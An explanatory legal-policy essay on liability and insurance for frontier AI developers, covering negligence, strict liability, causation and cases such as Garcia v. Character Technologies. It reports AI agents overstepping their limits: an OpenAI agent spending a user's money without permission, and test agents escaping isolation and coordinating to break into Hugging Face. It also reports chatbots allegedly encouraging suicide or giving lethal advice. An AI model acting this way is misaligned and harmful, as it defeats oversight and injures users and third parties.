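# Liability and mandatory insurance for frontier AI developers as incentives that apply whatever causes the harm

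## How tort law and liability insurance work, and why they are proposed for AI

Liability for AI developers is their legal responsibility to pay for harm their systems cause. In the United States it comes mostly from tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Legal scholars and members of Congress have proposed strengthening this liability for the most capable systems. Some proposals would make developers pay even when they took care. Others would add damages meant to punish or deter, or would require developers to carry insurance, as most states require drivers to.

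The proposals mainly target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Laws that single out these companies identify them by the computing power used to train a model, or by the company's spending or revenue.

AI policy usually sorts harms by how they come about. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Families of people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University say ChatGPT enabled the attack, and one suit cites the accused gunman's conversations with it, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026). Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its developer or user authorised. Americans for Responsible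 Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a small case in which Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, reportedly spent a user's money without permission, through a safeguard failure that might have allowed much larger losses. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes extreme versions of both, in which an advanced system escapes to pursue its own goals, or thieves steal it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Plenty of harm fits neither category, such as when a chatbot malfunctions and gives dangerous advice to someone who sincerely wanted help.

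### What a plaintiff has to prove

A tort is an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or property. The most familiar tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury, and that the breach caused the injury.

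A suit against OpenAI from 2026 is simple enough to run through the list. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, and that she died, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes it. (The parents also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. What follows treats the case as plain negligence.)

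The first element, duty, is probably the easiest to establish. According to an analysis in Lawfare, people and companies owe a general duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. A contract can sometimes limit this duty, but the duty exists without one, so a bystander who has never used ChatGPT can also hold OpenAI to it.

To prove breach, the parents would have to show that OpenAI was careless. They might argue that a reasonable company would have trained the chatbot to send such a user back to her doctor, and would have tested whether it did.

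Causation has two parts. The first, factual causation, depends on whether she would have died anyway, perhaps because she had already decided to stop the drug. The second, proximate cause, requires a direct enough link between the defendant's conduct and the injury, and it usually limits liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

A death counts as damage in a negligence claim, but lost revenue alone often does not, because courts are less willing to hear claims for purely economic losses. This could matter for AI because a cyberattack may halt a thousand businesses without injuring anyone or damaging property.

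Causation is disputed in the chatbot cases. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, and his parents allege in a 2025 suit against OpenAI that ChatGPT encouraged him, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI answered that, to the extent that anything caused the death, it was his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, among other things. OpenAI uses "misuse" here more broadly than policy people do, to include a user who departs from what the maker intended without wanting to hurt anyone else.

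A plaintiff's case is harder to prove when the technology is opaque. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a plaintiff has to tie the harm to a specific AI decision, when even the developer may be unable to explain how the system reached it, and that a system can keep changing after release. Several companies may also be involved. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, the interviewer asked Weil, a law professor at Touro, about a case in which one company trains a model, a second adapts it, and a third sells the result, which then hurts somebody. Weil said the victim could potentially sue all three. In most states, he said, the victim may collect the whole award from any one of them, and that company can then pursue the others for their shares. In the other states, each company pays only its own share, so the victim cannot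 recover the share of a company that has no money.

### Strict liability, and two kinds of damages

Liability for negligence depends on how careful the defendant was, whereas under strict liability whoever caused the harm pays regardless of care. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that someone who is hit by flying rubble near a blasting site, or who loses a hand to a neighbour's pet tiger, can recover damages even if the blaster or the neighbour took reasonable precautions. The law treats such activities as "abnormally dangerous", meaning that they are uncommon and can create large risks to others even when done carefully. Weil would put training and releasing frontier models in the same category.

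A second branch of strict liability covers defective products. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that the seller was careless. One reason courts give for this rule is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, better than the customer can. People still disagree about which of the two standards suits frontier AI.

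When a plaintiff wins, the court awards compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the victim's loss. A defendant who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a house may owe $3,000. These damages can also cover harms that are harder to price, such as pain and suffering. Courts can add punitive damages, but only for especially bad conduct. Under current law a plaintiff must show malice or recklessness to get them, Weil told AXRP, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to the compensatory award.

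### What a liability insurer does

A company can buy liability insurance against the risk of being sued. It pays the insurer a regular premium, and the insurer pays claims against the company up to a limit. The company usually pays the first part of any loss itself, called the deductible.

Suppose an AI company buys a policy with a $1 million deductible and a $50 million limit. If a court orders it to pay $10 million, the company pays $1 million and the insurer pays $9 million. If the court orders $80 million, the insurer pays $50 million and the company pays the other $30 million.

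Insurers base the premium on how often they expect such losses to happen. An insurer that expects one $9 million payout every twenty years needs at least $450,000 a year from this customer to break even, before its own costs and profit. If better testing before release would halve the frequency, the break-even premium falls to $225,000, and the insurer can offer part of that saving to a company that does the testing. Insurers also write conditions into the contract, such as particular precautions or prompt reporting of incidents, and may exclude some kinds of loss. If a company breaks the conditions, its insurer may refuse to pay.

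A company whose insurer will pay has less reason to be careful than one that must pay out of its own funds, a problem economists call moral hazard. Deductibles, conditions and risk-based premiums counter this, but only to the extent that the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one. Fire and motor insurers do that using long records of past losses. The record for frontier AI is short and includes none of the worst accidents it might cause. Insurance is also voluntary unless the law requires it, and a company that doubts it will ever face a large judgment may not buy it. Proposals for mandatory insurance address this last problem.

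### Why making developers pay should make them careful

The economic case for liability starts from externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. When OpenAI sells a product, the price reflects what the company and the customer gain and lose, but not any harm to a third person. Weil argues that making the developer pay for that harm leads it to take the loss into account.

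Suppose a new model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $500 million of damage to outsiders, and $2 million of testing would remove that chance. The expected harm is 1 per cent of $500 million, or $5 million, so the testing is worthwhile for society. A company that will never have to pay for the damage saves $2 million by skipping the testing. A company that will have to pay in full comes out $3 million ahead, on average, by testing, so it has a reason to test even if nobody orders it to.

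Weil regards this last point as liability's key advantage over regulation. A regulator who writes safety rules must know which steps make a model safe, and in Weil's view neither governments nor the leading developers know that yet. Liability leaves the developers, who have most of the expertise, to work it out. It also affects whether they release a model now or wait six months for better tools to inspect it, a decision that safety rules often don't address. Weil would keep both liability and safety rules, provided the rules do not displace the right to sue.

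For the mechanism to work, the harm must be concentrated enough for somebody to sue over it. Weil concedes that a tax is better suited to pollution, which harms very many people a little each. Courts must also get the amount of damages roughly right, though he thinks errors in individual cases matter little if they are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. The company must also understand its own risks.

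That last condition may not hold. Ramakrishnan, in a law review article on tort liability and frontier AI, argues that the prospect of lawsuits can be expected to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and that no change to the liability rules will adequately cure this. In a negligence case, for example, a company that never ran the alarming test has no memo showing that it knew of the danger. This objection is serious because the public relies heavily on these same companies to find the dangers. But it is a stronger argument against relying on liability alone than against having liability at all, because a company that faces no liability also has little to gain from looking for risks.

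### How American courts are making the law: Garcia v. Character Technologies

AI developers can be liable for harm under tort law, even though no general federal statute sets out when they must pay. Tort law in the United States is largely state law, and most of it is common law, meaning that judges developed it through decisions in individual cases. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, calls tort liability "an ambient legal phenomenon", meaning that it applies unless some law removes it, and no law removes it for software. Section 230, the federal provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover software in general.

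So the rules develop one lawsuit at a time. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on the same day. The states coordinated, used the same lawyers and reused long passages of text, but they filed separately (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the courts could reach different answers.

The best-known early ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case against the company that runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app shortly after he turned 14, formed a deep attachment to its chatbots, and died by suicide in 2024. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the app lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself (Duffy,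 *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026).

Her claims included strict liability for a defective design, and the company replied that this body of law does not apply because a chatbot is software, not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in central Florida, let the claim go ahead. Her order treats the app as a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from the ideas or expressions in it (quoted in Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The judge also let the negligence and wrongful death claims go ahead, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not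 outrageous enough (MLex, *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide*, 2025).

At that stage, a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Nobody had yet proved that the app was defective or that it caused the death. A district court's ruling also does not bind other courts.

Nobody will prove it in that case now, because Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, as did the parties to four other suits. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or, for good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). By October, RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) described all five cases as settled.

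The company's bankruptcy prompted that report. Character Technologies filed on 12 October 2026, listing assets of between $50 million and $100 million. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Lawsuits were only part of the trouble, since the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month. On 2 December it announced a sale of the app and business for $24.7 million in cash, plus a $20 million technology licence to Disney, with a court hearing set for 7 December, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Other families' suits are still open. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that it seeks to sell the assets free and clear of claims, so a buyer would take the business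 without its old debts, and those families would have to rely mainly on whatever money is left. Character Technologies is much smaller than OpenAI, but people who sue any company can collect only what it can pay, and a company that knows it could not pay a claim in full has less reason to worry about the amount beyond its means.

Congress could replace some of this case-by-case law with a statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let victims bring product liability claims against AI developers under federal law. A developer could be liable for an unreasonably dangerous system even if it had taken "all possible care". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that, under the bill, a company that deployed a system may be liable in place of an insolvent developer, a provision that closely fits the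 Character.AI story.

Garcia's suit concerned one death, and the defendant chose to settle. Lawmakers who single out frontier developers are concerned with larger events, for which the ordinary rules leave three questions open. The first is whether the prospect of paying damages gives a developer the same incentive to prevent harm whether the cause is a criminal, an agent beyond anyone's control or an ordinary fault. The second is how much of that incentive remains when the damage exceeds what the company or its insurer could pay. The third is which of the remedies proposed by scholars and legislators a court or legislature could actually adopt.

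## What it means for an incentive to be neutral about the cause of harm

A liability rule is cause-neutral when a developer can expect to pay the same share of the harm whether misuse, loss of control or an ordinary malfunction produced it. Suppose a developer expects its new model to do $6 million of damage to outsiders through criminal users, $3 million through agents that stray from their instructions, and $1 million through plain faults. If s is the share of each kind that it will have to pay, its expected bill in millions is

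6 × s(misuse) + 3 × s(loss of control) + 1 × s(malfunction),

and the rule is cause-neutral when the three shares are equal. If they all equal 1, the developer saves a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevents, of any kind. If they all equal a half, the rule is still neutral, only weaker. But suppose courts make the developer pay in full for stray agents and faults, and only a tenth of the harm that criminals do. A filter that costs $1.5 million and stops $4 million of criminal harm is then a bargain for the public and a bad buy for the developer, which saves $400,000 by installing it.

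The argument for a neutral rule draws largely on Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, and goes roughly like this:

1. The developer pays for the harm its model does to other people, and wants to keep that bill down.
2. The harm can come about in many ways, including some that nobody has thought of.
3. The developer knows better than a regulator which precautions prevent the most harm for the least money.
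4. So a single rule gives the developer a reason to guard against every cause at once, in proportion to the harm each might do.

The claim about the developer's knowledge is only comparative, since Weil thinks nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. He expects that a developer facing liability would probably adopt any clearly worthwhile safety rule without being ordered to. He adds that written rules work well for established safety practices but poorly for getting companies to look for new ones.

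A company can't plan for a specific danger it has never imagined, but it can take precautions that work even when it doesn't know what might go wrong, such as releasing a model to a few customers first, watching what its agents do, or delaying the release. A developer that has to pay only for harm from listed dangers benefits less from these general precautions, so it will tend to take fewer of them.

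### A rule that names its hazard

The AI Agent Accountability Act shows the alternative to a neutral incentive. The bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own by using tools, accounts and websites. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026, the day after Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

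MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that covers two groups. Operators, the people and firms that run agents, would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group from committing or attempting a hacking offence.

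The bill addresses a gap in the existing Act, which prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Dickinson Wright points out that it is hard to attribute intent to a company that did not know its agent was breaking in. At the hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made a similar point about computer crimes that no human intended, according to 葉 (2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

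The bill looks fairly neutral about what causes an agent to hack. A developer with poor safeguards could be liable whether the agent was following a criminal's instructions or had strayed from its instructions. But the bill wouldn't cover other harms, such as an agent wasting its user's money on unwanted purchases or a chatbot giving lethal medical advice. A company deciding where to put its next ten safety engineers would therefore have a new reason to assign them to preventing hacking, but not to other risks.

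Hawley's rhetoric is broader than this bill. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he told the hearing "if you break it, you pay for it" should apply to AI companies. The AI LEAD Act, his earlier bill with Senator Durbin, comes closer to that principle because claims under it depend on whether an AI system caused harm rather than on a list of dangers, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

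Naming a hazard still has advantages. A company can read the hacking bill and know what to prevent. Prosecutors could also act on an attempt, whereas an ordinary tort plaintiff has to wait for an injury, and some dangers are severe and well understood enough that nobody should wait. Other bills go further and name the precaution. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately (Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026)). A shutdown could stop an agent that is causing harm, but not a user who has already got what he needed from the model.

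Ordinary tort law is not written for any particular hazard, but whether it is neutral about the cause of harm depends on how its doctrines treat different causes.

### A user gets help making a pathogen

Suppose a man with some laboratory training uses a chatbot to learn how to grow and spread a dangerous virus, and people die. Weil gives a similar example of a risk that developers create but do not bear, in which an AI system helps terrorists build a bioweapon. A neutral rule would make the developer pay just as if its own agent had caused the deaths. Under existing law, the families would have a harder case because the developer contributed to the deaths only through a criminal's actions.

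Courts sometimes treat a later crime as a superseding cause, an independent act that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the injury. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the ammonium nitrate they said the bombers had used. In Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit, partly because it considered the bombers' crime unforeseeable and sufficient on its own to cause the injuries.

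Someone else's crime does not always free the defendant from liability, though. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, makes an exception when the likelihood of the crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A house-sitter who leaves the front door open all weekend can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the risk of burglary is what makes leaving the door open careless.

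The developer's position seems closer to the house-sitter's than to the fertiliser company's. Frontier developers test their models for help with biological weapons, so they can hardly call such a use unforeseeable. A company that runs its model on its own computers can also refuse a request as it arrives, whereas a fertiliser maker cannot control how a bag is used once it has left the warehouse. The law generally requires a defendant to have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it came about, so the families need not show that anyone predicted this particular man's method. Liability can therefore cover some unforeseen causes, but not kinds of harm that nobody could have expected.

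A defendant may escape liability even for foreseeable harm, because a court can decide that it owed the victims no duty. In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty of care in marketing and distributing their products. The chain from maker to shooter ran through distributors, dealers and other buyers, and the number of possible plaintiffs was enormous. A chatbot's developer deals with the criminal directly, which shortens the chain, but the number of people a pathogen might infect is even larger. Congress could settle the question. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

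Two more doctrines would reduce the developer's share even if the families won on duty and foreseeability. The families must show that the help made a difference, and the developer will answer that the man could have learned the same steps from a textbook or a rival's model. In states where each defendant pays only for its own share of the blame, a jury may be able to assign most of it to the criminal. If the harm comes to $10 million and the jury assigns him 80 per cent of the blame, the developer owes $2 million and the families collect almost nothing of the rest. If an agent had done the same damage by itself, there would be no criminal to whom the jury could assign that 80 per cent.

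RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) defends the discount, arguing that those who commit a crime should answer for it and comparing the Hawley–Murphy proposal to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use one of their cars to get away. The comparison works when the maker can do nothing about the robbery, but it weakens as the maker's control increases. If a car company could see each robbery being planned and could stop the engine at little cost, few people would excuse it so easily. The economic argument also doesn't require the developer to be a wrongdoer, only that it could have prevented the harm for less than the harm cost.

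### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from what it believed was an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share code and AI models. There was no criminal user to blame. OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents were responsible. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, a nonprofit that studies frontier models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

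OpenAI attributed the incident to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", Dickinson Wright reports. Others blamed human error in the way OpenAI had set up the test (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026)). This disagreement matters a good deal to engineers, but a court applying a cause-neutral rule could leave it unresolved, because OpenAI would owe the same amount whether the agents had schemed to get out or somebody had left a setting wrong.

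Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it declined to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build better defences. That sum was not an estimate of the damage. He told CNN that cooperation mattered more than confrontation at this point, and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026)). In September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. Liability makes developers pay for harm only when a victim is willing to bring a claim, and small technology firms have many reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

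On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it (California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026). It bases its right to sue on the staff time and resources it spent responding to the Hugging Face breach (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

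LASST has to show that OpenAI knowingly caused the break-in. Its complaint alleges that employees or officers did so with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", and that the company disabled its cyber safeguards and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint also relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). The statute is neutral about cause in that it stops defendants from using loss of control as an excuse, but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. LASST is also seeking an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, rather than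 damages. Winning might change how OpenAI tests its agents, but it would not make the company pay for the harm it did in July.

If Hugging Face had sued, it would have had to choose between two imperfect claims. The federal hacking statute lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000, which can include the cost of an investigation even if no machine was damaged, but it generally requires intent. Negligence does not require intent, but it often excludes purely economic losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied that limit to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. The businesses could not recover because the leak had not harmed their people or property. Hugging Face could argue that its case was different because the agents had entered its own systems. Firms that only lost a week's work because they relied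 on its platform would be much closer to the position of the businesses near the gas leak.

This rule reduces what a developer pays for a class of accidents. A physical accident that does $10 million of damage and a software outage that costs a thousand businesses $10,000 each do the same total harm, but the developer may have to pay only for the physical accident. Courts limit liability this way because one careless act could otherwise expose a defendant to claims from everyone who lost a sale. But cyberattacks are among the harms that AI agents already cause. Dickinson Wright reports that by November OpenAI had notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' conduct.

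In this incident OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents. When a customer runs the agent, contracts can shift the loss. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause does not remove an outsider's claim against the provider, but it may determine which of the two companies ends up paying.

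### Stolen and released model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Harm from stolen weights involves at least two sets of wrongdoers, the thieves and whoever uses the model afterwards, so the superseding-cause argument is stronger here than in the pathogen case. Victims' families would answer that a developer that guards valuable and dangerous weights carelessly is like the house-sitter who left the door open, because it creates an opportunity that thieves were likely to take.

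Having to pay for harm may not make a developer safer if it has no effective precaution to take. Weil concedes that developers may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign state, and he suggests some prescriptive rules together with direct government help on security. Liability would still influence earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model that would be disastrous in the wrong hands before anyone can protect it, and how many employees should have access to the weights. It can do little to improve security at a company that has already made those decisions sensibly and faces an intelligence service.

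A developer that releases a model openly publishes its weights and can never take them back. Users can then remove the safety training, and the developer can no longer refuse a request or cut off an account. Weil thinks that if Meta released its Llama 4 model openly and terrorists used a modified version to build a bioweapon, Meta could plausibly be liable. Meta would probably argue that both the modification and the crime broke the chain of causation. That argument has some appeal when a user has substantially rebuilt the product, but much less when the user only removed safeguards that everybody knew could be removed. A neutral rule would have its greatest effect just before release, when the developer can still weigh the benefits of openness against harms it will later be unable to prevent.

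A judgment also has to be enforceable against the company. 葉 reports that the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons. If somebody used that information to hurt people in Ohio, an American court might well award damages. But Weil notes in a companion piece, *The limits of liability* (2024), that such a judgment can be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the injuries happened. He proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that one between the United States and China is feasible.

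### A race that no single company caused

Weil's clearest concession is about competition between developers. He imagines that Chinese companies learn enough from Llama 4 to approach the frontier. OpenAI then feels pressure to move faster and take less care, and it releases a system that does harm. Weil writes that nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm. Meta's release contributed to it, but only through the free decisions of several other companies.

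Victims can still sue OpenAI, no matter who it was racing. If it has to pay for all the harm its system does, it has the right reason to slow down, as long as the benefits of hurrying are also benefits to the public, which may not be true in a race.

Suppose two developers have an even chance of winning a market worth $50 billion. One of them can raise its chance to 60 per cent by cutting six months of testing, which adds $2 billion of expected harm. The extra ten points are worth $5 billion to it, so it gains $3 billion even after paying for all the harm. But most of that $5 billion is its rival's loss, and the public gets little beyond having the product sooner. The rival then makes the same calculation, and both end up back at even odds, with $4 billion of additional expected harm between them. Full liability makes the race more expensive and might stop it in a smaller market, but it does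 not remove the incentive to race. Weil accepts that winner-take-all competition may distort developers' decisions in ways that charging them for harm to others doesn't fully correct.

Other harms have no suitable plaintiff. If AI-written falsehoods sway an election, millions of people are each slightly worse off, but none has an injury that a tort court would ordinarily recognise. Weil lists misinformation and election interference among the problems that liability can't realistically address. He adds that liability has little influence on governments, because the law often shields them from suits and their officials care more about political consequences than financial ones. If a government nationalised the leading developers, damages would largely stop working as an incentive.

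Public officials can sue in some cases where private victims can't or won't. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they put speed to market ahead of users' safety (Florida Attorney General's office). Dickinson Wright reports that the state wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. A suit like this can target one company's haste before anybody proves an individual injury, but it leaves out the competitors whose progress made the haste attractive, unless a state sues them too.

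To address the race among AI developers, Weil suggests international coordination and antitrust exemptions that would let them legally agree to slow down. Hawley wants AI companies to pay for the damage their products cause, but at the September hearing he rejected an antitrust exemption and opposed letting the companies collaborate or help write their own regulations.

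## Negligence or strict liability

Senator Hawley's maxim that whoever breaks something should pay for it is a fair description of strict liability. His hacking bill with Senator Murphy is closer to negligence, because a developer's liability depends on whether it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The choice of standard affects how careful a developer has reason to be and how much risky work it has reason to take on.

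Negligence is the default standard. In RAND's survey of existing law, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers already face considerable liability for harm their models cause, especially if they skip the testing and misuse safeguards that leading companies use. They also found much uncertainty, because courts have rarely applied these doctrines to AI and state laws differ.

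### What a negligence suit leaves out

A well-known test of carelessness comes from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The plaintiff therefore has to name a precaution, such as keeping an attendant on the barge, and show that the defendant could reasonably have taken it.

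Negligence works well for particular precautions and badly for the scale of an activity. Suppose a developer is deciding how many business customers may run its new agent, and admits them in groups of a hundred. Without monitoring, each group's agents will on average do $10 million of damage to outsiders. Monitoring costs $2 million a group and cuts the damage to $4 million. A court would readily find a developer careless for not monitoring, so the developer pays for it. The remaining $4 million of damage happens despite reasonable care.

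| Group of customers | Developer's profit after monitoring costs | Remaining damage to outsiders | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $13m | $4m | $9m |
| Second | $8m | $4m | $4m |
| Third | $3m | $4m | −$1m |
| Fourth | $1m | $4m | −$3m |

Under negligence, the developer admits all four groups, because each adds to its profit. It makes $25 million and outsiders lose $16 million, for a net gain of $9 million. Under strict liability, it must pay for the remaining damage, so it admits only the first two groups and keeps $13 million after those payments. The last two groups do more harm than good, but a plaintiff would struggle to win a negligence suit on that ground, because the developer monitored those agents as carefully as the others.

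Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) makes the classic argument that a negligence rule can get a firm to take the right care but still let it do too much of a dangerous activity. Economists call the scale of an activity its activity level. For a frontier developer, this might be the number of agents running at once, the hours they run unattended, or the number of experimental training runs.

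Negligence also gives a developer little reason to invent new precautions. Suppose $5 million of research would produce a method that cuts the remaining damage to $1 million a group. No court would fault the developer for failing to use a method that didn't exist yet, so under negligence the research saves it nothing. Under strict liability, the developer's profit after paying for damage rises from $13 million to $21 million, because it pays less for each group's damage and admitting the third group becomes profitable. After paying for the research, it is $3 million better off. Weil considers this a major advantage of strict liability, since reasonable care requires only well-established safety practices.

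The activity-level argument is weaker for the largest decisions. A plaintiff can argue that releasing a model at all was careless, and a frontier developer makes few enough major releases for a jury to examine one closely, but no one could examine every car trip that way. The argument is stronger for decisions of degree, such as whether an agent should work alone for two hours or twenty.

Victims also have trouble getting evidence. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short brief from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, says "victims can't prove what they can't see". A plaintiff claiming negligence would have to criticise choices about design, training and safety that the developer made in private. Strict liability removes that requirement, but the victim must still prove that the model caused the harm, and the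 developer may hold much of the evidence for that too.

### Frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity

One route to strict liability is to treat frontier development like blasting. The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to people or property;
- the likelihood that the harm will be great;
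- an inability to eliminate the risk through reasonable care;
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The newer Restatement (Third) reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

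Weil's case is strongest on the condition about care, if he is right that nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. But courts look at how accidents happen. In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), a federal appeals court declined to apply strict liability to a company that shipped a toxic chemical by rail through the Chicago area, where a tank car leaked. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence was an adequate rule. A developer would make the same argument about the Hugging Face break-in if a badly configured test caused it. The argument fails if agents schemed their way out of a well-built test. The cause of the accident, which a cause-neutral rule could ignore, may therefore decide whether strict liability applies.

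"Common usage" is harder still for the plaintiffs. Driving is dangerous even when everyone drives carefully, but it stays under negligence because so many people do it. Training frontier models looks uncommon because only a handful of companies do it, but hundreds of millions of people use the results. The Restatement (Third) counts supplying electricity or gas as common usage even where a single company does it, because the wires and mains reach most people's homes, and a developer's lawyer would argue that the same reasoning applies to ChatGPT.

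That comparison fits a chatbot well but is poor for an experimental agent on a developer's own computers, because the public doesn't yet use or benefit from the agent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a court describes the activity as supplying AI or as building and testing the most capable systems. The second description, which favours plaintiffs, seems more natural for accidents before release, but a judge could reasonably choose either.

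If plaintiffs won this classification, it could help them in misuse cases too. In Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft. Alaska's Supreme Court still held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable, because an explosion at the site was exactly the danger that storing explosives there created. Misuse of stolen model weights looks rather similar. Other courts might disagree, since the Restatement (Second) extends strict liability to harm caused by a third person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct but does not mention deliberate crimes.

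### The ARCH Act

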